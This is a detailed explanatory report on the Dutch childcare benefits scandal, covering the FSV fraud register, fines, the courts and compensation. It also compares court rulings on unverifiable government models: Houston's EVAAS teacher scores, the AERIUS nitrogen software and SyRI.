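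The suspicions came from within the tax administration and from tips by other public bodies, companies and private citizens. The evidence could be thin. Someone could be in FSV because a selection process had picked out their tax return for checking. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that staff of two large departments who investigated such signals generally did not report the outcome back to FSV. A taxpayer whose return turned out to be correct could therefore remain listed as a suspect. In one table of signals about tax returns, the fraud box was ticked in 46.9 per cent of cases, but because outcomes were usually missing, the box does not show whether a person had committed fraud.

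Officials could also export entries from the register in bulk. An employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the system could handle at most 20,000 to 30,000 signals per export, so anyone who wanted all of them had to export them in stages. The user manual set no restrictions on exports, and staff said that there were no agreements about them and that nobody checked them afterwards. If an official did correct an entry in FSV, the old version could still be in a colleague's spreadsheet.

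The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said in an article by the Dutch technology news site Computable that more than 250,000 people had been on the list for much too long, often wrongly. They did not know they were on it, so they could not defend themselves or ask to be removed. He said innocent people had suffered as a result. It was harder to establish what a listing had led to in each case. In May 2023, more than three years after the tax administration switched FSV off, the state secretary was still writing to parliament about investigations into its consequences.

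The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) fined the minister of finance €3.7 million, which Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022) called a record. The authority considered how serious the violations were, how long they had lasted and how many people they had affected, as well as the tax administration's earlier violations of data protection law. A letter to the Tweede Kamer breaks down the amount.

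| Violation | Fine |
|---|---:|
| No legal basis for the register | €1,000,000 |
| No properly defined purpose | €750,000 |
| Inaccurate data | €750,000 |
| Inadequate security | €500,000 |
| Failure to ask the privacy officer's advice during the impact assessment | €450,000 |
| Data kept too long | €250,000 |
| **Total** | **€3,700,000** |

According to the same letter in the Tweede Kamer papers, the authority blamed the tax administration, the ministry's senior officials and the minister for years of carelessness, negligence and discriminatory working practices. The state secretary called the verdict "hard and unmistakable".

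After the register was switched off, the tax administration still received tips, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later noted that it had almost stopped using them. The authority therefore wrote advice on how to handle tips. Some tips are true, and an agency that wants to act on them needs to record them. FSV might have done much less damage if staff had recorded the outcome of each investigation and removed people they had cleared.

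### The intent label and the missing record

An FSV entry could be just a suspicion. The intent label, "Opzet/Grove Schuld", was a judgement that a parent owed money through intent or gross negligence. It could block a personal repayment plan based on what the family could afford, or an out-of-court settlement of the parent's debts. The law that compensates victims of the benefits scandal provides a separate payment for parents who wrongly received the label, but they depend on the service to tell them whether they had it.

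The Raad van State reports in *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie* (2026) that one woman applied for this payment and the service refused, saying its systems contained no indication that she had received the label. She objected that it had given her too little information to check this herself.

The Netherlands' highest general administrative court, part of the Raad van State (Council of State), heard her case. At the court's request, staff demonstrated at the hearing how they search for the label, which can be in several systems that together form the parent's debt collection file. The search method has changed over the years, most recently in March 2026, so parents who got the same answer in different years may have had their files searched differently.

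In an interim ruling on 25 November 2026, the court decided that the service does not have to hand over the whole collection file when it refuses the payment. The search results determine what it must disclose.

| What the service finds in the collection file | What it must disclose |
|---|---|
| It refused a personal repayment plan or debt settlement for a reason other than the label | The information about that refusal |
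| No sign that the parent asked for either, but a standard repayment plan applied | The documents about the standard plan |
| Nothing about a request for either, and no standard plan | How it searched in her case and in which systems, with a response to what she has said about the existence of information |

The last situation is the hardest for a parent because she has no document to examine. The court held that the service cannot simply answer that it found no label. She may never have had one, but the record may also be gone, or staff may have looked in the wrong place. If she knows which systems they searched, she can at least point out one they missed.

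In its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2025), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) describes a data file from this period that surfaced in 2024. The file is supposed to show which documents the service sent to which parents and who received them. Until then, the service often could not establish whether parents who lost their benefit for not answering a letter had been given a fair chance to reply. Officials still had to determine whether the file was reliable.

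The ruling does not establish that the woman had the label. The service has ten weeks, until early February 2027, to investigate and make a new decision. The court will then give its final judgment.

### Counsellors' notes in the same system

The Benefits service also uses data to find parents who need help. Its programme Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") offers a counsellor to parents who will probably have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit. The counsellor explains the debt, corrects wrong details with the parent and can help with applying for a repayment plan. Participation is voluntary.

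The service chooses most of these parents with an algorithm of the same name. In 2020 it began using a predictive risk model but soon stopped because privacy safeguards were missing. It restarted the model in 2021, but an evaluation found that counsellors were offering help to parents who could easily repay. Since 2022 the service has used a simple search that ranks parents by their number of outstanding childcare benefit debts and takes account of their ability to pay. The search does not predict anything or learn from earlier cases.

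The Algemene Rekenkamer judged this tool very useful. The service had approached 7,885 parents since 2022, and counsellors estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of their contacts came from the algorithm. By June 2024 they had completed the programme with 1,841 parents. Corrections had lowered the amount parents had to repay in 536 cases and raised it in 296. Parents who had to repay more may also have benefited, since correcting a mistake early can prevent a larger debt later.

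The auditors were concerned about what happened to the information afterwards. Counsellors store their notes of conversations in TVS, the system that had kept the second nationalities, and also record there when a parent refuses to correct a detail. Colleagues who handle supervision, objections or fraud can read these records and use them as evidence. The counsellors work in supervision teams and often have supervisory tasks. A parent who tells her counsellor that she forgot to report a pay rise could therefore be giving information to a fraud investigator. The auditors reported no case of this, but they could not rule out that the notes would lead to an investigation.

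They also found that the service had no up-to-date privacy impact assessment for the tool, which breached European data protection law. The service did not test whether the search indirectly discriminated against certain groups. Staff moved parents' data between systems by hand, and the service had limited knowledge of which accounts had access to the environment where the algorithm ran.

Dienst Toeslagen admitted that it did not meet all the requirements for responsible use of algorithms. In a December 2024 policy document, it had promised not to repeat past mistakes, and it had scheduled improvements to its many algorithms. This one did not have the highest priority, partly because it was meant to help people and partly because the service wanted to replace it with a new predictive model. The auditors rejected the first reason because privacy risks matter just as much when a tool is meant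 to help. They held the minister responsible and expected improvement during 2025. The minister's letter in the audit report does not mention the tool, although he responded in more detail in a separate annex.

On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010 published *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency summary of an article in the newspaper de Volkskrant, which had found that the service was still using the tool. The service had also not entered the tool in the Dutch algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use, so parents cannot look up how the search works.

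The service could easily write an entry, because a ranking by debts and ability to pay takes only a few sentences to explain. But a parent deciding whether to accept a counsellor also needs to know who will be able to read what she tells the counsellor. The service could tell her in the letter offering help, or keep the counsellor's notes where fraud staff cannot open them.

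## Who was held to account in the Netherlands

Parliament, the data protection authority, prosecutors and judges have all examined the childcare benefits scandal. Most looked at how the Benefits service reclaimed money from parents. Only the data protection authority imposed a penalty for the use of nationality in the risk score, and that penalty was against the minister.

### Parliament and the cabinet

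In July 2020 the lower house set up a committee to find out what ministers and senior civil servants had known about the harsh treatment of parents. The committee questioned them under oath in November. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), came out on 17 December.

The committee blamed every branch of the state. Cabinet and parliament had passed a law that left hardly any room for individual circumstances. The Ministry of Finance had run childcare benefit as a mass process and wrongly branded parents as deliberate fraudsters. The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the policy, had fallen far short. Administrative judges had helped keep the harsh practice going for years.

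The committee also described a case of many hands, without using the term. Responsibility was spread over several ministries, and senior people cared more about policy and politics than about what happened to parents. Some feared the financial or legal consequences of admitting a mistake. The committee wrote that for too long nobody at the top saw how serious the problems were and took responsibility for the whole, and it did not accept any of these reasons as an excuse.

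Parliament wanted a report before Christmas, so it told the committee to concentrate on ministers and top officials. The assignment excluded the role of lower officials, as well as blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality. The committee therefore did not try to find out who had put the citizenship indicator into the model or who had approved it.

The cabinet of prime minister Mark Rutte resigned over the report on 15 January 2021. Eric Wiebes, who had been state secretary for finance from 2014 to 2017, left government the same day. Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister of social affairs, had given up the leadership of the Labour Party a day earlier, and Wiebes's successor Menno Snel had already resigned in December 2019. The scandal damaged Rutte's career much less than those of the other three, because an election was due in March anyway. His party won it and he led the next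 cabinet too.

A full parliamentary inquiry then examined the government's fight against fraud more broadly. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), again found that all three branches of the state had failed and warned that new scandals could happen.

### Papers that parliament did not get

Parliament could judge only from what ministers and officials told it. The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag found that the lower house had repeatedly received late, incomplete or wrong information. The committee also had to wait for documents and sometimes got only part of them. In several cases officials had considered the legal or political result they wanted when deciding what to release. Bad record-keeping also played a part, since the ministries had great difficulty reconstructing events even for their own ministers.

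When the house asked for everything about the risk model in 2021, the state secretary replied that the model itself could not be handed over and that the papers might be incomplete. Members of parliament could read about the model but could not run it on test cases to see whom it selected.

Parliament learned of a much larger gap in April 2026, when two state secretaries, Eelco Eerenberg and Sandra Palmen, disclosed that the ministry had rediscovered a "data vault" (datakluis) with tens of millions of documents about the scandal. It is unclear whether this is the vault that holds the old nationality records. The documents should have gone to the parliamentary inquiry, which had finished two years earlier. According to *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026), an ANP news agency report on Dagelijksestandaard.nl, an employee of the tax administration knew about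 the collection in 2022, when officials were still gathering papers for the inquiry. Palmen had heard of it in late July 2025, about nine months before she told parliament. In August 2026 the two state secretaries said they regretted the delay but denied that anyone had meant to hide information.

It matters whether that denial is true, because withholding papers from a parliamentary inquiry is a crime, according to Pieter Omtzigt, a former member of parliament who helped expose the scandal (NPO Radio 1, *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal*). Opposition parties called for a criminal investigation in a debate on 10 September. Eerenberg refused to report his officials to the police while it was uncertain whether they had withheld the documents deliberately (Nieuws.nl, *Eerenberg*, 2026). He wanted to wait for further work by the accountancy firm BDO and a separate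 committee.

Members of parliament were suspicious of the ministry's part in these investigations too. The cabinet let them read, in confidence, BDO's drafts and the written comments BDO had received on them, according to *Vertrouwelijke inzage versies BDO-rapport Datakluis* (2026), a letter on 1848.nl, which republishes parliamentary papers. On 4 December the government also released a first set of documents about when it had informed parliament, as announced in another letter on 1848.nl, *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis* (2026).

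We cannot tell from the number of documents whether any of them would have changed the inquiry's conclusions, since many could be duplicates or routine correspondence. The inquiry could not check the documents before reaching those conclusions.

### A fine paid with public money

The committee left the question of nationality to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. On 25 November 2021 the authority fined the minister of finance €2.75 million for three violations. The Benefits service had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used citizenship as an indicator in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The minister admitted all three and said the service should never have used the indicator.

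Under data protection law, the minister was the "controller", the party legally responsible for how the service used personal data. This rule avoids the problem of many hands because the responsible party is known in advance. The authority therefore did not have to find out which employee had chosen the indicator, and it could finish the case without judging anyone's personal conduct.

The ministry paid the fine to the treasury, so in effect the state paid itself, and parents received none of the money. A fine leaves a company with less money for its owners, who may then demand changes, but a ministry has no such owners. If it cut services to parents to make up the loss, it would hurt the people it had already wronged.

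The fine still had some value. It forced the minister to respond formally to a finding of discrimination, and he accepted it. The authority also took the tax administration's earlier violations into account when it fined the ministry again in 2022 for the fraud register FSV. But the first fine came far too late to stop the conduct. The authority had received a tip about second nationalities in April 2017, and by the time it imposed that fine, the service had removed the indicator and scrapped the whole model.

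### Why prosecutors declined

In May 2020 the Ministry of Finance reported its own Benefits service to the public prosecution service. The ministry suspected discrimination and *knevelarij*, an offence committed by officials who demand money they know people do not owe. In January 2021, about a week before the cabinet fell, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation.

Prosecutors could not charge the Dutch tax service itself, because it was part of the state, which is immune from prosecution. The Supreme Court had confirmed this immunity in 1994, in a case about pollution at a military airbase. The court reasoned that ministers already answer to parliament for what the state does.

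Individual officials do not have the same general immunity, but prosecutors saw no sufficient suspicion against them. *Knevelarij* requires the official to know that the money is not owed. An official who reclaimed a family's entire benefit in 2015 would be hard to convict, because the country's highest administrative court had allowed this in its judgments for years.

The argument for immunity is weaker in this case because it assumes that parliament can hold ministers to account, and parliament was getting incomplete information. Prosecutors deferred to parliament on the conduct of the state, but parliament had told its committee to leave out the lower officials, whom prosecutors could have charged.

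### The administrative courts

A parent could challenge a recovery in a district court and then appeal to the Council of State. The judges usually upheld the decision. The law required a parent to prove her childcare costs, and if the service lowered her benefit afterwards, she owed the whole difference. The Council of State read this to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid all her costs had no right to any benefit. The service then had to reclaim everything, regardless of the effect on the family.

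The law's history gave this reading some support. In 2004 the Council of State's own advisory division, which comments on bills, recommended a hardship clause so that the service could depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused. According to the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, the cabinet argued that the service had to work like a machine and that exceptions would put sand in the gears. Parliament considered adding the clause anyway but dropped the idea. A judge could reasonably conclude that the legislature did not want exceptions.

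The committee disagreed. It concluded that the law had not compelled the harsh practice, because general principles of good administration, including the principle that measures must be proportionate, apply even where a law contains no hardship clause. The court's later conduct supports this conclusion. On 23 October 2019, although the law had not changed, the Council of State ruled that the service could award benefit for the part of the costs that a parent had paid, and that it had to weigh her interests before reclaiming money.

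No higher court could review the Council of State's case law, so the judges reviewed their own rulings. In October 2021 a working group of district judges concluded that their courts had protected parents too little and had mostly followed the Council of State, even where the results troubled them. A month later the Council of State acknowledged that it had kept to its strict line for too long, and its president apologised. These reviews explain the case law well, but they came two years after the Council of State had changed course and did not reopen the cases of parents who had lost.

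The judges had little reason to examine the risk model. They had to decide whether a parent was entitled to the money, which did not depend on why the service had picked her file.

### Civil courts and the claims of children

A parent who wants damages from the state can go to a civil court, but an earlier loss in administrative court may count against her, because Dutch civil judges normally treat a government decision as lawful unless an administrative judge has annulled it. Engwirda (2025) describes two cases from 2023 in which the state's liability depended partly on this rule. The parents won both, in the district courts of Overijssel and Rotterdam.

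The government did not appeal against the Overijssel judgment. It told parliament, in answers published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, that it did not want to face wronged parents in court, but that it would contest the point about old decisions in future cases. In another set of answers published there, it said it did not want to prove afterwards, family by family, that the service had taken parents' interests into account. Some of the state's liability therefore rests on the government's choice not to contest it.

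Children have now begun to sue as well, with different results. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the Hague District Court held the state liable to the children of one mother. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* that the state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight years, and that she lost her home twice. The state had already admitted liability to the mother, but argued that it owed the children nothing more because two of them had received €8,000 each and the third €6,000 under a scheme for children.

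The court agreed with the state that the rules the service had broken protect the person who applies for benefit, so breaking them did not automatically make the state liable to her children. But the judges found it liable on another ground, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges the government to consider the interests of any child affected by a decision. These children depended on the family's income, and the state could foresee what would happen when it kept adding new recoveries and deducting them from other benefits. By ignoring that, it had breached an unwritten duty of care towards the children.

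The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that other children cannot simply rely on it. It has not yet set an amount. There are signs that other problems in the family also harmed the children, so the judges will first hold a hearing on how to proceed. They urged both sides to settle. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about the judgment to the state secretary on 3 December on behalf of three parties in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

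Five months earlier, children from another family had lost in the district court of Midden-Nederland. The state had also recognised their mother as a victim, but this time it contested her claim that it had acted unlawfully. It produced records showing that the service had asked her for documents and then sent reminders. The judges held that the family had not shown which decisions were unlawful or why. In July the family could still appeal.

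Even parents who prove in court that the state is liable may wait years for compensation. A court in Almelo ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards a couple from Nijverdal. In September 2026 an independent investigation linked the family's psychological complaints to the scandal, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026). Their lawyer said it was the first time anyone had established such a link in a civil case. The family was still disputing the amount of compensation.

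### Compensation when the files are poor

Most parents do not sue. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and it later set up several schemes for parents with larger losses. It has now finished nearly all the individual assessments of who was wronged, according to the September progress letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026).

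The remaining claims are for additional damage, such as a lost house or poor health. About 16,000 parents are waiting for a decision on these, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). In mid-August the service was working on only 2,770 of their applications. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel completes about 300 cases a month. It needs to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. At its current pace it would finish fewer than 5,000 more cases by then, when it needs to finish more than 10,000. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss the target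 and that a year's delay costs about €200 million.

Normally a Dutch court can make an agency pay a penalty for each day that it decides late. The Council of State has set that penalty at zero for these applications until 3 June 2027, because it believes that penalties will not speed up the service and may slow it down. A parent can still win a judgment that the service is late, and the service then has two weeks to decide, which the Council admits is unrealistic, but it pays no penalty for missing that deadline. The Midden-Nederland district court kept imposing penalties after the Council first ruled this way in June, and Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reported that the Gelderland court did too. On 2 December the Council confirmed its position, while conceding that it fits badly with the effective legal protection that parents need.

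Establishing who was wronged has been harder. A parent could qualify if the service had stopped her benefit because she had not replied to a letter that it never sent or she never received. In the early fraud cases, which officials handled by hand, nobody had kept a central record of correspondence. In 2020 officials assumed that the records for other parents were just as incomplete. State secretary Eerenberg (2026) wrote to parliament that this assumption was an important reason for making the parent's own account decisive.

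The assumption was at least partly wrong. Much of the service's mail was automated, and the file that surfaced in 2024 recorded those letters. Staff had warned before then that so many missing letters was implausible. The government's internal auditors examined the file, and parliament received the results in February 2026. Between then and the end of June, the state used the file in eight civil cases, and in each it found letters to parents it had compensated on the basis that no letters existed.

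The family that lost in Midden-Nederland was one of them. Together its members had received €718,250, more than a quarter of the fine for discrimination. Critics in parliament asked whether the state had paid this without good reason. Eerenberg answered that the court had not ruled on that, and that the record shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether the parent replied. Eight families who chose to sue are also weak evidence about the roughly 34,000 parents whom the state has recognised as victims of institutional bias, its term for treating parents as suspects from the start.

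Eerenberg will not repeat all the assessments, because he thinks this would be unworkable and would frighten parents. He has also promised that nobody will have to repay compensation. This is sensible, even if some payments were mistaken. For years the service treated a missing receipt as proof that a parent was not entitled to benefit, and it would be unjust to make those parents suffer again because the service could not find its own letters.

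The schemes for additional damage take the same generous approach. Dienst Toeslagen's *Handleiding MijnHerstel* (2025) allows assessors to accept a link between the benefit problems and a loss, such as losing a home, if the event probably happened, fits the parent's story and matches the dates of the tax administration's actions. In a civil court, the parent would have to prove both the damage and its cause, according to further government answers in Officiële Bekendmakingen.

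### Harm from the score and harm from the law

The recovery rules did more harm than the risk score, which only helped the service decide whom to check. The cabinet resigned over the recoveries, and the state pays compensation for them.

The score itself mostly caused delays, and parents without Dutch citizenship were more likely to face them. A parent would struggle to show a civil court that a delay had cost her enough to be worth claiming. The fine for this discrimination went to the treasury.

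Some parents suffered both kinds of harm: the model selected them unfairly, and the service reclaimed everything after a reviewer found a small mistake. To separate the two causes, an investigator would need to know which parents the model selected, what the reviewers found and whether the service would have discovered the mistake anyway. The compensation schemes don't require this. That spares parents an almost impossible burden of proof, but the government can pay tens of thousands of people without learning how many of them the model harmed.

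### Individual officials

The state has paid and several ministers have resigned, but much less is known about what happened to the civil servants. Jaap Uijlenbroek, the director-general of the tax administration, left his post in early 2020, but his departure was not a finding of personal fault. The parliamentary committee questioned senior officials in public, which seriously tested the reputations of some.

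None of the forums described here judged lower-ranking officials by name. The committee was not asked to, the data protection authority addressed the minister, and the courts ruled on decisions or on the liability of the state. The tax administration may have disciplined employees internally, but there has been no public account of who chose the citizenship indicator, who approved it and what they knew about its effects.

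One official, Sandra Palmen, became well known for having objected. In 2017, as a legal specialist at the Benefits service, she wrote in a memo that the service had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Since late 2024 she has been the state secretary responsible for compensation, and she waited nine months to tell parliament about the vault.

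## Courts and unverifiable models in Houston and the Netherlands

Dutch judges could decide benefit cases without looking at the risk model, but in other cases the calculation itself was in dispute. Teachers in Texas, a Dutch conservation group and several Dutch civil rights organisations went to court over models they could not check, and each won at least part of the case. The judges faulted the authorities because outsiders could not tell whether the models were right, but did not establish that the models were wrong.

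### Teacher scores in Houston

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. These ratings, called value-added scores, are meant to isolate the teacher's own contribution. SAS, a private software company, calculated them with a program called EVAAS. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

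The United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlined the calculation in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). EVAAS compares the average growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. SAS then divides the result by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The resulting Teacher Gain Index determines the teacher's rating.

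| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or higher | Well above |
| From 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| From −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| From −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

As a simplified example, suppose a teacher's students gained 4.02 points less than average, with a standard error of 2.00. Her index would be −2.01 and her rating "well below". If the gap were 3.98 points, her index would be −1.99 and her rating "below". The teachers' expert told the court there is no meaningful difference between these two results.

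A teacher could still lose her job because of the difference. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged school principals partly on whether it met that goal. In each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, it kept between 75 and 80 per cent of these teachers.

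### Why nobody in Houston could check a score

SAS treated its software and method as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or the district. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone to do so. It gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their students showing the share of each student's teaching they were responsible for.

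A teacher could therefore spot a student who did not belong on her list, but could not work out how removing him would change her score. To calculate that, she would have needed SAS's equations and code, the test results of all her past and present students, and the results of the students across the state SAS compared them with. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores.

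Even when the district found a mistake, it did not promptly correct the score. It told teachers that SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, that the district would have to pay again, and that the rerun could change every other teacher's report. One correction can affect other scores because teachers are scored by comparison with each other. If SAS moves a strong class from one teacher to another, both teachers' results change, and the average used to judge everyone else may shift slightly.

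The court called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher could verify her own score only with the data behind all the others. Correcting one class's data would probably change another teacher's score very little, and the opinion contains no figures on how often a rerun would change a rating. But a very small change would be enough to alter the rating of a teacher with an index of −2.01.

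### Why only one of the teachers' claims survived

The local teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). The suit relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law. A public school teacher's job counts as property for the length of the contract. The district asked the court to dismiss the whole case without a trial, and in May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith dismissed every claim except one.

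That claim concerned procedure. Before a school district dismisses a teacher, it must give her the reason in enough detail for her to show any error. Smith relied on a 1982 appeal ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The appeal judges found this unfair, although the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. Smith thought the teachers' case was even stronger in one respect, because laboratories have an accepted way of detecting cocaine, while academics still disagree about whether value-added scores measure good teaching.

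The district replied that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. In the Wisconsin sentencing case, judges had accepted a secret COMPAS score that did not determine the outcome. Smith did not believe that the Houston score had such a limited role, given the district's targets for removing teachers with low scores. The district also objected that the constitution does not allow teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but answered that those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights, and that the right remedy would be to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

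The other claims failed because they attacked the policy itself. The teachers argued that judging them by EVAAS was irrational, but the constitution requires only a conceivable link between a policy and a legitimate aim. One of their own experts had conceded that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on standardised test results. Their vagueness claim failed because they knew that a low score could lead to dismissal. They also claimed that making supervisors adjust classroom ratings to match the scores violated their right to equal treatment. This failed because Smith did not regard the practice as a way of classifying teachers.

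A district may judge teachers by even a crude measure, as long as the teachers can check that their scores were calculated correctly. This is because judges defer to elected school boards on what good teaching is, but not on whether an accused person has had a fair chance to answer, which judges know as much about as any board.

The ruling let the procedural claim go to trial but did not decide whether the district had broken the law. At this stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the party resisting dismissal. The two sides settled in October 2017, so there was no trial. The national union, the American Federation of Teachers, said the settlement in practice ended the firing of teachers based on value-added scores, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. The district had stopped using SAS's scores in 2016 but had kept open the possibility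 of returning to them.

SAS never had to disclose its program, and no court established whether any teacher's score was wrong. The union had identified twelve members whose contracts the district moved to end over low scores. All of them resigned, retired or changed jobs without going through the formal dismissal procedure, where they could have contested the evidence.

### Nitrogen permits and the AERIUS software

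Less than two weeks after the Houston ruling, the Dutch Council of State decided a case about farms. The people who could not check the model were opponents of the applicants, and nobody in the case was suspected of fraud.

Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry settles on nature reserves and damages sensitive habitats such as raised bogs. In 2015 the Dutch government started the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS) to reduce this nitrogen and let new farms, roads and houses use part of the expected reduction. Applicants had to use AERIUS, government software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected areas. A province could then grant a permit by referring to a general assessment of the whole programme.

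Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a foundation that protects the Peel bogs, challenged six permits issued by the province of Noord-Brabant. One allowed a new farm with 300 dairy cows, 70 young cattle and 320 pigs. The foundation complained, among other things, that outsiders could hardly see the assumptions, forecasts and calculations behind PAS and AERIUS.

The Raad van State (Council of State)'s *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017) concerned projects that needed neither a permit nor a notification because they deposited no more than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare a year (a mol is a chemist's measure of quantity). The province said calculations had shown that these projects together would do no harm. But the calculations were not in the report it cited, and the government had not published them elsewhere. Officials had explained them orally to the court's technical advisers in July 2016, without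 inviting the foundation, and the slides from that meeting did not contain them either. The Council concluded that neither the foundation nor the judges could assess the claim.

Other figures had similar gaps. The provinces had estimated how many farms would close, but nobody could see how they had reached the estimate. The programme also counted on voluntary changes in feed and farm management to cut ammonia, a nitrogen compound, by 3 kilotons a year, although the forecast was a cut of 9.5. The government had not shown why this margin was large enough, even though it looks cautious.

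The Council warned that partly automated decisions can put the parties to a case in unequal positions, because people who face what is to them a "black box" cannot check how the authority reached its decision. The Council therefore ordered the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme fully, in time and without waiting for a request, so that others can examine them or have an expert do so, and contest them with reasons. Judges need the same material to decide whether a permit is lawful.

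The word "choices" is important because it covers programmers' decisions, which Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, treats as no less important than the data they put in. The parent in the childcare example would need to know both that the register listed her centre as 38 kilometres away and that the Benefits service treated long distances as a warning sign.

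The public health institute RIVM, which took over the management of AERIUS in 2015 and 2016, examined the software and found that it worked correctly. That does not answer the Council's objections. RIVM looked at how AERIUS processes emissions and models where the nitrogen ends up, while the Council mainly criticised the government's forecasts and safety margins, which can be unjustified even if the software calculates correctly. RIVM was also checking software under its own management, partly by comparing it with its other systems.

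The Council gave the ministers a chance to repair the defects, which it thought they could probably do, and refused to suspend the permits in the meantime. It also asked the European Court of Justice whether European nature law allowed such a programme, and that law eventually decided the case more than the missing calculations did. In its final judgment on the six farms, Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), the Council held that a province could not grant a permit by relying on the programme's general assessment, whether or not the farm's nitrogen would increase. In July 2019 it applied the same rule to a plan for the Utrecht ring road, in Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201701683/6/R3*.

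In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court extended the duty of openness to property valuations, in a case where the tax official could at first only refer to the computer for the prices per square metre. According to Parket bij de Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:PHR:2023:1012* (2023), which quotes the judgment, an authority does not have to hand over information that it cannot consult itself. But if an owner wants to check an automated valuation, the authority must make sure that the owner can inspect the choices, data and assumptions behind it.

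These rulings did little to help parents in the childcare benefits scandal, although the Benefits service was still running its risk model at the time. The duty applies to calculations that an authority bases its decision on, and the service did not base its recoveries on the score.

### SyRI and the right to private life

In February 2020, the Hague District Court considered how people were selected for investigation under SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Municipalities, the tax administration and other agencies could have their files linked and run through a risk model. Analysts at a government inspectorate examined the people the model picked out and submitted a risk report, in effect a flag, on anyone they thought deserved investigation. The agencies then decided whether to investigate.

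Several civil rights organisations sued the state over the legislation rather than a particular report, so they did not have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. That would have been difficult, because the law did not require the authorities to tell people about reports on them.

The organisations feared that SyRI was a self-learning system that searched for patterns in huge amounts of data, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), The Hague District Court wrote that it could not tell who was right, because the state had not disclosed the model, its indicators or any other information that would let the court verify the state's description. The state withheld the model and indicators because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them.

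The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that the judges accepted the aim, agreeing that detecting fraud is a "pressing social need". They did not decide whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to provide a legal basis.

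SyRI failed the necessity test, which requires a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. The court held that a government using new technology has a special responsibility to find that balance. The legislation did not state which facts could point to a higher risk or how the model worked. People could therefore hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and those without one could not find out whether the state had handled their data properly.

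The secrecy also prevented the court from assessing whether SyRI discriminated. Nazir reports in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* that the authorities used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods, where there was a substantial risk of stigmatising people for their income or ethnic origin. Without seeing the model, the judges could not check whether the state had good safeguards against this. They also objected to the amount of data the agencies could link, and to the lack of an independent check in advance on whether a project needed it all.

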